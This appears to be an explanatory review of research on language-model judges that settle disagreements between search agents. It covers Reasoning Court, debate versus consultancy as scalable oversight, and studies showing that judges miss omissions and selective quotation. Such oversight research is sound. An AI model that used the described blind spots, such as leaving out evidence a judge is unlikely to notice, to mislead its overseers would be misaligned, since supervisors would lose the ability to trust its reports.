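# Can a language-model judge pick the better-supported answer when two research agents disagree?

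## What is the judge asked to decide?

A search agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that looks things up before it answers a question. When two agents give different answers to the same question, another language model, the judge, can read what they produced and decide on an answer. Developers use judges to get better answers from several attempts at a hard question. AI safety researchers study them because people may soon have to judge the work of systems that know more than they do, and settling a disagreement between two agents is a small-scale version of that problem.

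In an invented example, two agents get the question "What is the birth country of the architect of the Marlund lighthouse?" Agent A searches for the lighthouse, reads that Ida Brekke designed it, searches for Brekke, finds an opening line about "a Norwegian architect" and answers Norway. Agent B follows the same steps but, before answering, also looks for the word "birthplace" on Brekke's page. A sentence far down the page gives the birthplace as Gothenburg, where Brekke's Norwegian parents had settled. Agent B answers Sweden, which is correct.

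An agent's trajectory is the full record of its work, including its reasoning, its searches and what they returned. An observation is the text returned by a search or another tool. This distinction matters to a judge because an agent cannot write its own observations, but elsewhere in the trajectory it can say that Brekke grew up in Oslo without a page that supports it.

Search agents typically produce trajectories by a loop named ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, built the original version around Wikipedia, and it runs like this:

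1. The model reads the question and writes a thought, such as a plan to find the architect first and the birthplace second.
2. It writes an action. "Search" asks for the page on a named subject and returns its first five sentences, or five similar titles if no such page exists. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. "Finish" hands in an answer.
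3. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the record as an observation.
4. The model reads the whole record so far, writes its next thought, and continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. Yao and colleagues allowed five or seven, depending on the task.

A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation; it only adds to what the model reads at the next step. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026) writes the whole trajectory as a sequence of instructions, question, thought 1, action 1, observation 1, thought 2, and so on to the end. With these tools, an observation is a fragment of a source, so Agent A received only the top of Brekke's biography.

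### What the judge gets to read

At a minimum, the judge gets the two final answers. If those are just "Norway" and "Sweden", it has no evidence to weigh. It can only rely on what it already knows about Ida Brekke or pick the answer that sounds more likely, so the task mostly tests the judge's own knowledge.

*Reasoning Court* (Wu and Cardie, 2025) gives the judge both trajectories, which makes the task more like an audit. The judge can check each conclusion against the observations and catch an agent that made something up. In the lighthouse example, it can also see the sentence about Gothenburg. But it has to notice why that sentence matters, because the flaw in Agent A's record is a search it never made, not an invented fact.

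Long research tasks make this harder because the trajectories can be too long to put side by side in one model's input. Those in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word pieces) each. *ParallelMuse* (2025) condenses each trajectory into a short report and passes on the reports. Lee and colleagues argue that summaries lose information, so they instead give their judge tools to fetch the final answers, search a trajectory for keywords, or read a chosen stretch of steps in full. With either method, the judge decides from only part of the record, which is chosen by whoever writes the summaries in the first case and by the judge itself in the second.

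A judge may also get arguments instead of trajectories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge never sees the story. The models may quote the story. Software marks quotations that match the text as verified, and the judge is instructed to trust only those. This stops fabrication but not selective quotation. A model arguing for Norway could accurately quote "a Norwegian architect" and leave out Gothenburg. The judge now has to consider what each side has left out, which is a different skill from checking a log. It also has less information to check with. In the similar set-up of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the models first reason in a private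 section, and the judge sees only the argument.

Finally, the judge can have the source documents. Khan and colleagues include an "expert" judge that has the full story, to estimate the best possible performance, and a "naive" judge that has only the question and the two answers. The expert judge hardly needs the agents, since it can read the story and answer. Comparing these two judges with the one that reads the agents' arguments shows how much of the story's content the arguments convey.

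Open research on the web has no equivalent of "the full story". The closest thing is a judge that can run its own searches. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive judges, which work from a fixed packet of material, from active judges, which gather missing evidence before they decide. An active judge could open Brekke's page and read to the bottom, but it is then doing research as well as judging, and can make the same mistakes as the agents.

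### Picking an answer or writing one

In selection, the judge returns one of the agents' answers. In synthesis, it writes its own answer from the agents' material or from memory.

A judge that selects one of the two answers can be right only when at least one agent is. If that happens on 70 questions out of 100, the judge can get at most 70 right. Synthesis, where the judge writes a new answer from both trajectories, has no such limit. Lee and colleagues note that on long tasks each trajectory may hold only part of the solution. For example, one agent may have found the architect and the other the biography. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) argue for selection in *TRACE*, because writing a new answer when a right one already exists adds a step that can go wrong. Their selector is a small trained network that scores trajectories and returns the answer from the best one, so it cannot introduce errors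 by rewording the answer.

Many judges may either pick one of the agents' answers or supply their own. Wu and Cardie's judge picks when the answers differ. If neither agent finds an answer, it writes one from the evidence they gathered, or from its own knowledge if that evidence is not enough. A single score for such a judge combines both abilities, so readers have to look at the cases separately to see whether it recognised a good answer or supplied one.

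### Two procedures with one name

"Debate" has two meanings in this literature, and results about one say little about the other.

In discussion-style debate, the agents respond to each other without a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) have several copies of a model, usually three, answer a question independently. They then show each copy the others' answers and ask it to update its own, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The copies usually end in agreement. Other versions of this kind of debate finish with a majority vote.

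In judged debate, the agents address a judge and don't have to agree with each other. Khan and colleagues assign each of two models an answer to defend. The models write their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds, seeing what the other wrote in earlier rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser form in which a proposer produces and defends an answer, a critic may agree or disagree, and the judge decides whether the proposer is right. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from round-robin debate.

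If Agent A and Agent B discuss the lighthouse, the result depends on whether Agent A changes its answer after reading about Gothenburg or Agent B gives in because Agent A sounds confident. In judged debate, Agent A can keep arguing for Norway to the end without harm, provided the judge can tell which argument is better.

To find out whether opposition helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge can usually ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy with a consultant who argues for the correct answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In the "open" variant, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and the same judge scores as well as the consultant would alone. That makes open consultancy a tougher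 comparison whenever the consultant is right more than half of the time. It is also closer to ordinary life, since a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

Judged debate and consultancy are both studied as forms of scalable oversight, methods that let a weaker supervisor check the work of a more capable system. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, in the hope that a judge can follow an argument between experts without being able to produce it. Nobody can yet run the experiment with people and superhuman machines, so researchers put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding the source text or using a smaller model as judge. They also have to rule out that the judge already knew the answer, which is why *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker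 AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats the judge's beliefs before the debate as essential. A judge choosing between two research agents need not be weaker than they are, and in Wu and Cardie's system the same model fills all three roles.

### Correct and better supported

An answer is correct if it is true, and better supported than a rival if the evidence the agents gathered favours it more strongly. The correct answer is often the better-supported one, but an answer can be either without being the other.

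Suppose Agent B had skipped its last lookup and written "Sweden" because the underlying model had learned about Brekke in training. The answer would be correct, but nothing in the trajectory would support it. Real agents also give answers they learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all search tools and found that models could still answer a good share of the questions in benchmarks meant to test searching. HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages, has the same weakness, and *DeepStress* (2026) advises against testing search agents on it without also measuring how they do with no search.

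Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, give a strict test for missing support. Their model sees only part of a device log, and that part is insufficient if two possible full logs would leave exactly the same visible text but require different answers. Agent A's evidence fails the same test, since "a Norwegian architect" fits someone born in Oslo or in Gothenburg. One can settle the question for device logs by constructing the two full logs, but nobody can list all the possibilities for ordinary prose, so support becomes a matter of degree, which is partly why a judge is needed.

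An answer can also be well supported but false, as Agent B's would be if Brekke's biography had the birthplace wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents in this situation by placing documents with a false answer among their search results, and agents do adopt such answers. A judge that sees only what the agents retrieved may endorse the error too, but it is hard to say that it judged badly.

Most benchmarks score only correctness, which in practice means agreement with an answer key. FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a factual claim, refutes it, or doesn't give enough information, began as an exception. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the original competition, in which a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict earned points only if the system also returned at least one complete set of evidence sentences. Yao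 and colleagues, like Wu and Cardie, use FEVER without that condition and score only the verdict.

Answer keys can contain mistakes. After the FEVER competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims on which at least one system's answer had disagreed with the key. They found that 87 had been wrongly labelled "not enough information" when the evidence existed. Yao and colleagues also found outdated answers in HotpotQA.

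Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to score both properties in *TRACE*, which is unrelated to the selector of the same name. They multiply three numbers: 1 or 0 for whether the final answer is correct, a measure of efficiency, and a measure of reasoning quality, the last two raised to adjustable exponents. Reasoning quality includes evidence grounding. For each claim in the answer, another model estimates the probability that the cited evidence implies it. The grounding score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one unsupported claim lowers it sharply. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a wrong answer gets zero overall even if it is well supported.

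Much of the evidence on judges comes from tests in which the judge is told to prefer the better-supported answer but is scored on whether its choice was correct. A judge that follows its instructions is therefore marked wrong when it chooses a false answer backed by sources over a correct one that an agent happened to remember but did not support.

### Four cases

How much a judge can contribute depends on what the agents hand it. In the lighthouse example, where Sweden is right:

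| Case | Agent A | Agent B | How the judge can end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Sweden | Sweden | Keep the answer |
| Exactly one right | Norway | Sweden | Select Agent B's answer |
| Both wrong in different ways, or silent | Norway | Denmark, or no answer | Synthesis only |
| Both wrong in the same way (a shared error) | Norway | Norway | Synthesis only, against agreement |

When the judge can only choose between the two agents' answers, overall accuracy is the share of questions both agents get right, plus the share only one gets right multiplied by how often the judge picks the right answer on those questions. If both agents are right on 50% of questions and only one is right on 20%, a coin flip gives 60% overall accuracy and a perfect judge gives 70%. Better agents raise overall accuracy even if the judge doesn't improve, so a high overall score is weak evidence of good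 judging.

Khan and colleagues supply one correct and one incorrect answer for each debate, so all their debates fall under "exactly one right". A judge of real research has no such guarantee. If the answers differ, one may be right or both may be wrong. If they match, both may be right, or both agents may have made the same mistake, such as reading no further than "a Norwegian architect".

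## How often does the judge choose correctly when the agents disagree?

Wu and Cardie ran the most direct test of this. When exactly one of their two search agents had the right answer, the judge chose it in 84% of cases on FEVER and 91% on HotpotQA, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is now very old. The newer studies discussed below don't report this figure for pairs of search agents, but one includes enough data to estimate it at about 63% to nearly 100%, depending on the task and the model.

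### How Reasoning Court works

Wu and Cardie's system goes through these steps:

1. Two agents get the same question and work on it separately, each in the ReAct loop. They have up to five steps on FEVER and seven on the other datasets.
2. The judge receives the question, both final answers and both full trajectories.
3. It checks whether each agent reasoned only from what it observed, looking for logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invented facts.
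4. If the answers differ, it picks the one with the more accurate and coherent reasoning and briefly explains why.
5. If neither agent produced a usable answer, it writes its own. The instructions forbid it to leave the answer blank.

Some of the judge's instructions concern scoring more than evidence. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, an answer counts only if it matches the answer key word for word (exact match), so the prompt tells the judge to prefer the shorter of two equally valid answers. When GPT-4o-mini answered HotpotQA questions without search, asking for brevity in the prompt raised its score from 0% to 28.4%.

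On FEVER, the judge also gets four rules for telling "refutes" from "not enough information", and all four favour "not enough information" when evidence is missing. One test claim was that the video game *Civilization IV* "was hailed as a masterwork of filmmaking". Neither agent found relevant evidence. One answered "not enough information", the other treated the lack of evidence as a refutation, and the judge correctly sided with the first. The judge may have weighed the agents' reasoning or just applied the rules. The same bias could also have contributed to a mistake about the cast of *The Road to El Dorado*, where the judge chose "not enough information" over a correct "supports".

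The three datasets require different kinds of search. On FEVER and HotpotQA, the agents have to find the right articles in Wikipedia. MuSiQue questions take several steps to answer, like those in HotpotQA, but each comes with 20 paragraphs, some irrelevant, and the agent uses their titles to choose which to open.

Wu and Cardie tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from each dataset and averaged the main scores over three runs. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, on 100 of those questions. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations out of date. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-14B scores between 76% and 85% on HotpotQA, depending on the method, compared with 42% for GPT-4o-mini with the judge. That gap is large, even allowing for the fact that Qwen3-14B works from supplied passages, which is easier than finding them.

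### When one agent was right

| Dataset | Questions with exactly one agent right | Judge right | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95 | 80 | 84.2% | 76–90% |
| HotpotQA | 53 | 48 | 90.6% | 80–96% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit a small sample. Both intervals are far above 50%, so the judge did better than guessing. They overlap a good deal, so the data don't show that it judges better on HotpotQA than on FEVER. Wu and Cardie don't give this breakdown for MuSiQue.

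A coin toss is a weak baseline here, though, because the group includes every question that only one agent answered correctly. That seems to include pairs where the other agent ran out of steps and gave no answer, and choosing between an answer and a blank takes little judgment. Wu and Cardie don't say how many pairs were like this.

Someone looking at two different answers also doesn't know that one of them is right. Wu and Cardie report the judge's accuracy on all the questions where the agents' answers differed or were empty, and it is much lower:

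| | FEVER | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini answering without search | 56.2% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| A single ReAct agent | 53.8% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| The judge | 66.1% | 28.2% | 26.0% |

In the HotpotQA breakdown, the agents disagreed on 196 questions and were both wrong on 143 of them, which even a good judge can do little about. The judge nearly always found the right answer when an agent had it, but its answer was right on less than a third of the questions where the agents disagreed.

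The first row of the table helps rule out the possibility that the judge ignores the agents and answers from memory. On MuSiQue, answering from memory is almost never correct, so the judge must be getting its answers from the trajectories. On FEVER, it is slightly more accurate than a single agent, so it's harder to tell how much the judge relies on what the agents found.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for contested questions, meaning those on which the agents gave more than one answer. An ordinary language-model judge got 25.7% of contested MuSiQue questions right, against 24.6% for a majority vote. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the judge got 41.5% and the vote got 44.0%. These figures include questions that no agent got right, so they don't measure how often the judge picked a correct answer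 when there was one. They do show that a judge doesn't always beat a majority vote.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Almost every error on FEVER can be accounted for. Wu and Cardie give counts for three of the four cases in the previous section's table. Subtracting these from 500 leaves 283 questions that both agents presumably got right. The sum below assumes that the judge kept all of those answers.

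| Case | Questions | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents right | 283 | 283 | 0 |
| Exactly one right | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Both wrong in different ways, or silent | 34 | 5 | 29 |
| Shared error | 88 | 1 | 87 |
| Total | 500 | 369 | 131 |

That gives 369 correct answers, or 73.8%, which fits the reported 74.0%. Only 15 of the 131 errors are bad picks, so a judge that never picked wrongly would have raised accuracy by three percentage points. Two thirds of the errors are shared errors, where the judge had no disagreement to settle. This isn't very surprising, because the two agents were the same model, run at the setting that makes its output least random.

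On FEVER, the judge can also be compared with a harder baseline than a coin toss, which is always accepting the same agent's answer. Without a judge, the agent stage scored 70.0%, or 350 questions. If that is the score of one of the two agents, then that agent was right on 67 of the 95 questions where only one was, since both were right on 283. Always accepting its answer would therefore have scored about 71% on those 95 questions. The judge got 13 more of them right than that baseline. It also correctly answered six questions that both agents got wrong, and together these account for nearly all of its four-point gain.

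The same sum doesn't match the reported score for HotpotQA. Subtraction leaves 189 questions that both agents answered correctly, and 189 + 48 + 10 + 0 = 247, or 49.4%. The reported score is 42.2%, about 36 questions fewer.

The error is almost certainly in the count of 189 questions that both agents got right. A single agent scored 36.2% on HotpotQA, or 181 questions, so two such agents can't both be right on 189. If they were both right on only 153, the judge's total would be the reported 42.2%. The average agent would then score 35.9%, very close to the reported figure, which the adjustment doesn't guarantee. So roughly 36 questions seem to have been scored wrong by exact match and left out of all three published groups.

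Wu and Cardie don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is wording. If the key has "Richard Nixon" and both agents answer "President Richard Nixon", a person sorting the results would count them as right, but exact match would count them as wrong. This can't happen on FEVER, which has three fixed labels, and FEVER is the dataset where the numbers add up. Wu and Cardie may instead have left out pairs with one wrong answer and one blank, since these don't quite fit any of the published definitions. But they count a FEVER pair that looks like this as a case where both agents failed, which is evidence against that explanation.

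If wording is the reason, the 91% on HotpotQA reflects a more lenient standard than the headline score. It could still be a reasonable measure of how often the judge picks the right answer, but readers shouldn't combine it with the exact-match scores.

### What the judge and the trajectories add

Wu and Cardie also changed or removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the exact-match scores for GPT-4o-mini:

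| Set-up | FEVER | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no judge | 70.0% | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Three agents, most common answer wins | 65.8% | 38.6% | 30.6% |
| Agents reason without searching, then a judge | 64.8% | 36.4% | 10.2% |
| Judge sees only the final answers | 66.6% | 37.4% | 31.0% |
| Judge sees the full trajectories | 74.0% | 42.2% | 36.0% |

The full system outperforms a single agent by 4.0 points on FEVER, 6.0 on HotpotQA and 5.6 on MuSiQue. When the agents reasoned without searching, the judge improved on them by 1.6 to 2.0 points. This is consistent with a judge being more useful when it can check the reasoning against observations.

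The comparison with the judge that saw only final answers looks like even better evidence for this, with gaps of 7.4, 4.8 and 5.0 points. But that judge differed in other ways too:

- Its instructions asked it to consider relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail, with nothing about preferring the shorter answer and no FEVER rules.
- It had to return one of the agents' answers, so it couldn't synthesise. On HotpotQA, the full judge got ten answers right after both agents had failed, which is worth 2.0 of the 4.8 points.

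Asking a judge for depth and detail could lower its exact-match score. That probably isn't the main cause here, because the HotpotQA gap is still 5.0 points under F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. But the experiment changes the material, the instructions and the permitted outputs all at once, so it doesn't show how much the trajectories contributed.

On FEVER, the judge that saw only answers scored lower than having no judge. The agents' prompts may explain this. Wu and Cardie tried two prompts on FEVER, the original ReAct examples and an improved set that teaches the agent to identify the main names in a claim and look up the missing detail. With the original prompt, one agent scored 64.8% and the judge raised that to 65.6%. With the improved prompt, the judge raised the score from 70.0% to 74.0%.

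Most of the improvement from 64.8% to 74.0% came from better agents. Before the agents improved, the judge added only 0.8 percentage points (four questions). Wu and Cardie conclude that the judge's performance depends on the quality of the trajectories it gets.

The label of the answers-only set-up suggests that it used agents with the original prompt. If so, the fair comparison on FEVER is 66.6% for the judge with only the answers against 65.6% with the trajectories, and reading the trajectories gave no advantage. If the three-agent vote used the same agents, that would explain why it also scored below a single agent.

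With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full system scored 48% on HotpotQA, against 37% for a single agent, and 42% on MuSiQue, against 33%. On FEVER it scored 73%, against 47%, but Claude scored about 70% there by reasoning without search, so the search agent did unusually badly and the judge had many easy mistakes to fix. With 100 questions and one run, these numbers are imprecise.

### Estimates for newer models

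Lee and colleagues tested three open models that were recent in April 2026: GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. In their main tests, the same model served as agent and judge. They don't report the cases where exactly one of two agents was right, but their results allow an estimate.

When exactly one of two MiniMax-M2.5 agents was right on BrowseComp, a set of obscure factual questions that take a lot of browsing, the judge picked the right answer an estimated 97% of the time. This estimate assumes that the judge was always right when both agents were right and always wrong when both were wrong. A single agent was right on 50.2% of questions (P1), and at least one of two agents was right on 60.9% (P2). Both agents were therefore right on 2 × P1 − P2 = 39.5% of questions, and exactly one was right on 2 × (P2 − P1) = 21.4%. The judge scored 60.2% overall, so under these assumptions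 it picked correctly on 60.2 − 39.5 = 20.7 of those 21.4 points.

The table below gives the lowest and highest results of the same calculation across all three models. One judge could search the trajectories with tools. Another read only the agents' final responses, which included a short explanation and a stated confidence. The last column shows the result of using no judge and taking the answer of the agent that reported higher confidence.

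| Benchmark | Judge with trajectories | Judge with final responses | More confident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 93–100% | 90–96% | 88–93% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (same kind of question, fixed set of documents) | 94–100% | 76–94% | 86–92% (two models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) | 80–86% | 58–77% | 68–70% |
| DeepSearchQA (the answer is a complete list) | 63–86% | 56–65% | 66–68% |

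These estimates are rough because Lee and colleagues used about 150 questions per benchmark, with at most three pairs of trajectories per question, and a one-point change in overall accuracy moves an estimate by around five points. Rescued answers also raise the estimates. When MiniMax-M2.5 judged the weaker GLM agents on BrowseComp, the same calculation gives 106%, which is impossible for a rate of correct picks. That judge must have rescued some answers or been given favourable pairs by chance.

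The judge's near-perfect results on BrowseComp are less impressive than they look, because choosing by the agents' stated confidence comes close to matching them. An agent that fails on BrowseComp usually reports low confidence in its answer. Lee and colleagues remark that search trajectories tend to be either clearly right or clearly wrong, which makes selection easy. On Humanity's Last Exam, confidence is a poorer guide, and the judge that could search the trajectories outscored confidence-based selection by 10 to 17 points. This is probably the best current evidence that reading the agents' work helps a judge choose.

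That judge also beat the judge that saw only the final responses in 11 of 12 comparisons. Both judges could write their own answers, so this avoids one of the problems with Wu and Cardie's test, although the judges' prompts still differed. The benefit seems to come mostly from seeing the agents' observations. In runs with eight agents, hiding the agents' thoughts from the judge lowered its average score by less than three points for every model, and by almost nothing for MiniMax-M2.5.

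Lee and colleagues examined MiniMax-M2.5's failures on Humanity's Last Exam in which at least one of eight agents had answered correctly. In 13 of 19 cases, the judge had retrieved the correct information but then misread or ignored it.

Zhou and colleagues got a different result on shorter searches. They used seven datasets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with 16 agents per question and six versions of the agent model. The judge was Qwen3-32B, an older model than those Lee and colleagues used. For five of the six agent versions, a judge that saw only final answers did better than one that read summaries or one with tools to search the trajectories. On long web searches, the judge with only final answers averaged 76.6% and the judge with tools averaged 68.9%, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. Giving a judge the full record therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, though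 the older model may have been unable to use the tools well.

Blank answers also matter in their data. On BrowseComp-Plus, 28% of the trajectories from one of their agent models, gpt-oss-120B, ended with no answer. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two agents, yet it scored 65.5% on average across the long-search tests, while a single agent scored 59.7%. A natural explanation is that the procedure discards blanks first, so an agent that answers beats one that doesn't. By the same calculation as before, the vote is right about 73% of the time when only one agent is right. Zhou and colleagues' trained selector, which does use the search evidence, is right about 82% of the time. That is about 32 points better than choosing at random, but only about 9 points better than the vote.

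Other success rates also need to be compared with random picking. In *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, a selector chose among four candidate answers. When at least one candidate was right, it chose correctly in 176 of 204 cases, or 86%, which is close to Wu and Cardie's figure for FEVER. But several candidates were right in most of those cases, and the reported score for random picking implies that a random choice would have succeeded about 81% of the time.

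### Judging or answering afresh

A judge might also do well because it works out the answer itself while reading. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tested this by comparing a judge with the same model answering without seeing any candidates. Seeing the candidates helped when several were right, but the results were inconclusive when exactly one was right.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) had three outside models compare two pieces of reasoning and vote for one. Its results favour having the outside models answer the question independently instead. Both studies concern reasoning over a given problem, where a fresh attempt takes little compute. For a research question, a fresh attempt means repeating the search, which a judge that only reads the trajectories avoids.

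### Harder questions

None of these averages show how much a judge's accuracy varies with the question. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, using 15,336 questions from four reasoning benchmarks. They generated many candidate solutions to each question, had a judge rank them, and counted how often it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one. In one comparison of 12,477 questions, the judge did so about 85% of the time, again close to Wu and Cardie's figure.

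How often the judge chose correctly depended strongly on how often the model that wrote the candidate solutions could answer the question. On questions where correct solutions were rarest, the judge preferred wrong reasoning more often than right. Its advantage over chance reached half its eventual size on questions where about 15% of the solutions were correct. To check whether the judge was influenced by seeing few correct solutions in the list, Ji and colleagues gave it lists with exactly two right and six wrong solutions, and the pattern remained. They attribute this to questions with few correct solutions also producing wrong ones that are hard to tell from the right ones.

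This pattern didn't hold for one setting of the model that wrote the candidates, where the judge's accuracy barely changed with the share of correct solutions. The candidates also contained only reasoning, with no search results to check. A search result that settles the question might help a judge on hard questions too.

But if research agents behave similarly, the usual way of measuring judges overstates their accuracy. When two agents each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, exactly one is right in half of all attempts, compared with fewer than one in ten when each has a 5% chance. Tests limited to cases where exactly one agent is right therefore contain mostly questions of medium difficulty and few hard ones, where a judge is most likely to reject the correct agent.

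## When does the judge favour the answer with less research behind it?

The judge can favour the less-researched answer when the less-informed agent draws a cautious conclusion that fits the little it found, while the better-informed agent relies on a debatable inference. Wu and Cardie describe one clear case but don't report how often this happens. Experiments on related tasks suggest why a judge might choose this way, and why always trusting the longer search wouldn't fix the problem.

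### The El Dorado case

One FEVER claim was that the animated film *The Road to El Dorado* "stars Jim Cummings". One agent made an extra lookup, found that Cummings voices the character Hernán Cortés, and answered "supports", which matches the answer key. The other agent did not find this and answered "not enough information". The judge had both trajectories, including the line about Cortés, but chose "not enough information".

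Wu and Cardie suggest that the judge may have given too little credit to the extra lookup. They also suggest that the word "stars" may have misled the judge, because it usually implies a leading role and Cortés arguably isn't one. They think the judge should have preferred the more thorough agent either way.

If the judge ignored the lookup, it made a plain mistake. If it read the line but didn't count voicing Cortés as starring, its reading of the claim was defensible, but "not enough information" would be an odd verdict, since the line stated what the role was.

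The judge's four FEVER rules may have contributed too. They concern "refutes", which neither agent answered, so they shouldn't apply here, but they may have made the judge more cautious in general. In all three FEVER examples that Wu and Cardie print, the judge chose "not enough information", and it was right in two.

One of those two is the claim about *Civilization IV* and filmmaking, where one agent treated the lack of any mention in its sources as disproof. This mistake is common enough that the fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a strict rule against it, with three worked examples. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) argues that a missing mention counts as evidence only when the source is complete for the exact scope of the question. A full cast list without Cummings's name would be good evidence that he isn't in the film, but the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article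 would not. No source lists everything that anyone ever called *Civilization IV*, so the cautious answer was right.

The judge got *Civilization IV* right and *El Dorado* wrong, as would a judge that always preferred the cautious answer. Its success on *Civilization IV* therefore doesn't show that it was weighing the evidence. In the *El Dorado* case, one agent had found an observation that bore directly on the claim about Cummings, while neither agent had found one about *Civilization IV*.

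### Why a thin search can look sound

Wu and Cardie's judge checks each agent's reasoning against that agent's own observations. Its instructions don't cover whether either agent searched enough, or whether one agent's observations undermine the other's conclusion. In the El Dorado case, the less-informed agent passes the check because it found nothing that settled the claim and answered accordingly. The better-informed agent equated voicing a character with starring in the film, an inference the judge could object to.

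The same thing could happen with the lighthouse. A careful judge could catch Agent A's leap from "a Norwegian architect" to Norway. If Agent A had instead answered that the birthplace was unclear, its reasoning would have been flawless, even though it never looked for the word "birthplace".

This mechanism is plausible, but it is inferred from one example. Wu and Cardie don't say how many of the judge's 15 wrong picks on FEVER favoured the agent that did less research, though they list the problem among the system's limitations.

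Language models also aren't typically too cautious. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models tended to answer even when their evidence was insufficient. In the second round of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims where the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. A judge without the FEVER rules might well make the opposite mistake and side with an agent that claimed too much.

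### How well do models notice what is missing?

Language models are much better at finding something wrong in a text than at noticing that something is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked which elements were missing. Three models, all now old, scored about 99.5% at finding lines inserted into poems but only 30% to 74% at finding removed lines. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant parts of its input, because a gap contains no text to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation.

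A judge has a harder task because it has no complete version to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to judging in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They gave a judge the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note meant to record it. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

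Telling the judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes, both those with a missing fact and correct ones. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. At a false-alarm rate of about 6%, the best prompt of this kind caught 37% of the notes with a missing fact, compared with 8% for the best of the eight ordinary designs. That prompt needed extended reasoning, which the ordinary designs ran without, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

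Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys with planted errors. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. In one comparison that subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, and the rate for omissions may not differ from zero. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can challenge a written answer but has to solve the original problem to discover a missing one. Similarly, a judge that reads only the less-informed agent's trajectory has to work out for itself which search is missing.

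A judge that sees both trajectories has an advantage over these reviewers, because the search that one agent didn't run appears in the better-informed agent's trajectory. The judge only has to compare the two to find what is missing. This makes the El Dorado mistake more surprising and probably easier to prevent.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) shows how well a judge can spot a skipped step when the expected steps are known. He simulated a customer-support desk with a written procedure that requires, for example, an eligibility check before any refund. He then introduced faults into correct runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply to the customer was unchanged, including 50 where a refund was made without the eligibility check. A judge given only the request and the reply couldn't tell these 200 runs from correct ones. The same small model, told to check each step of the full record,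 flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction also mattered. When the judge was given the full record but told to assess only the reply, the difference between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

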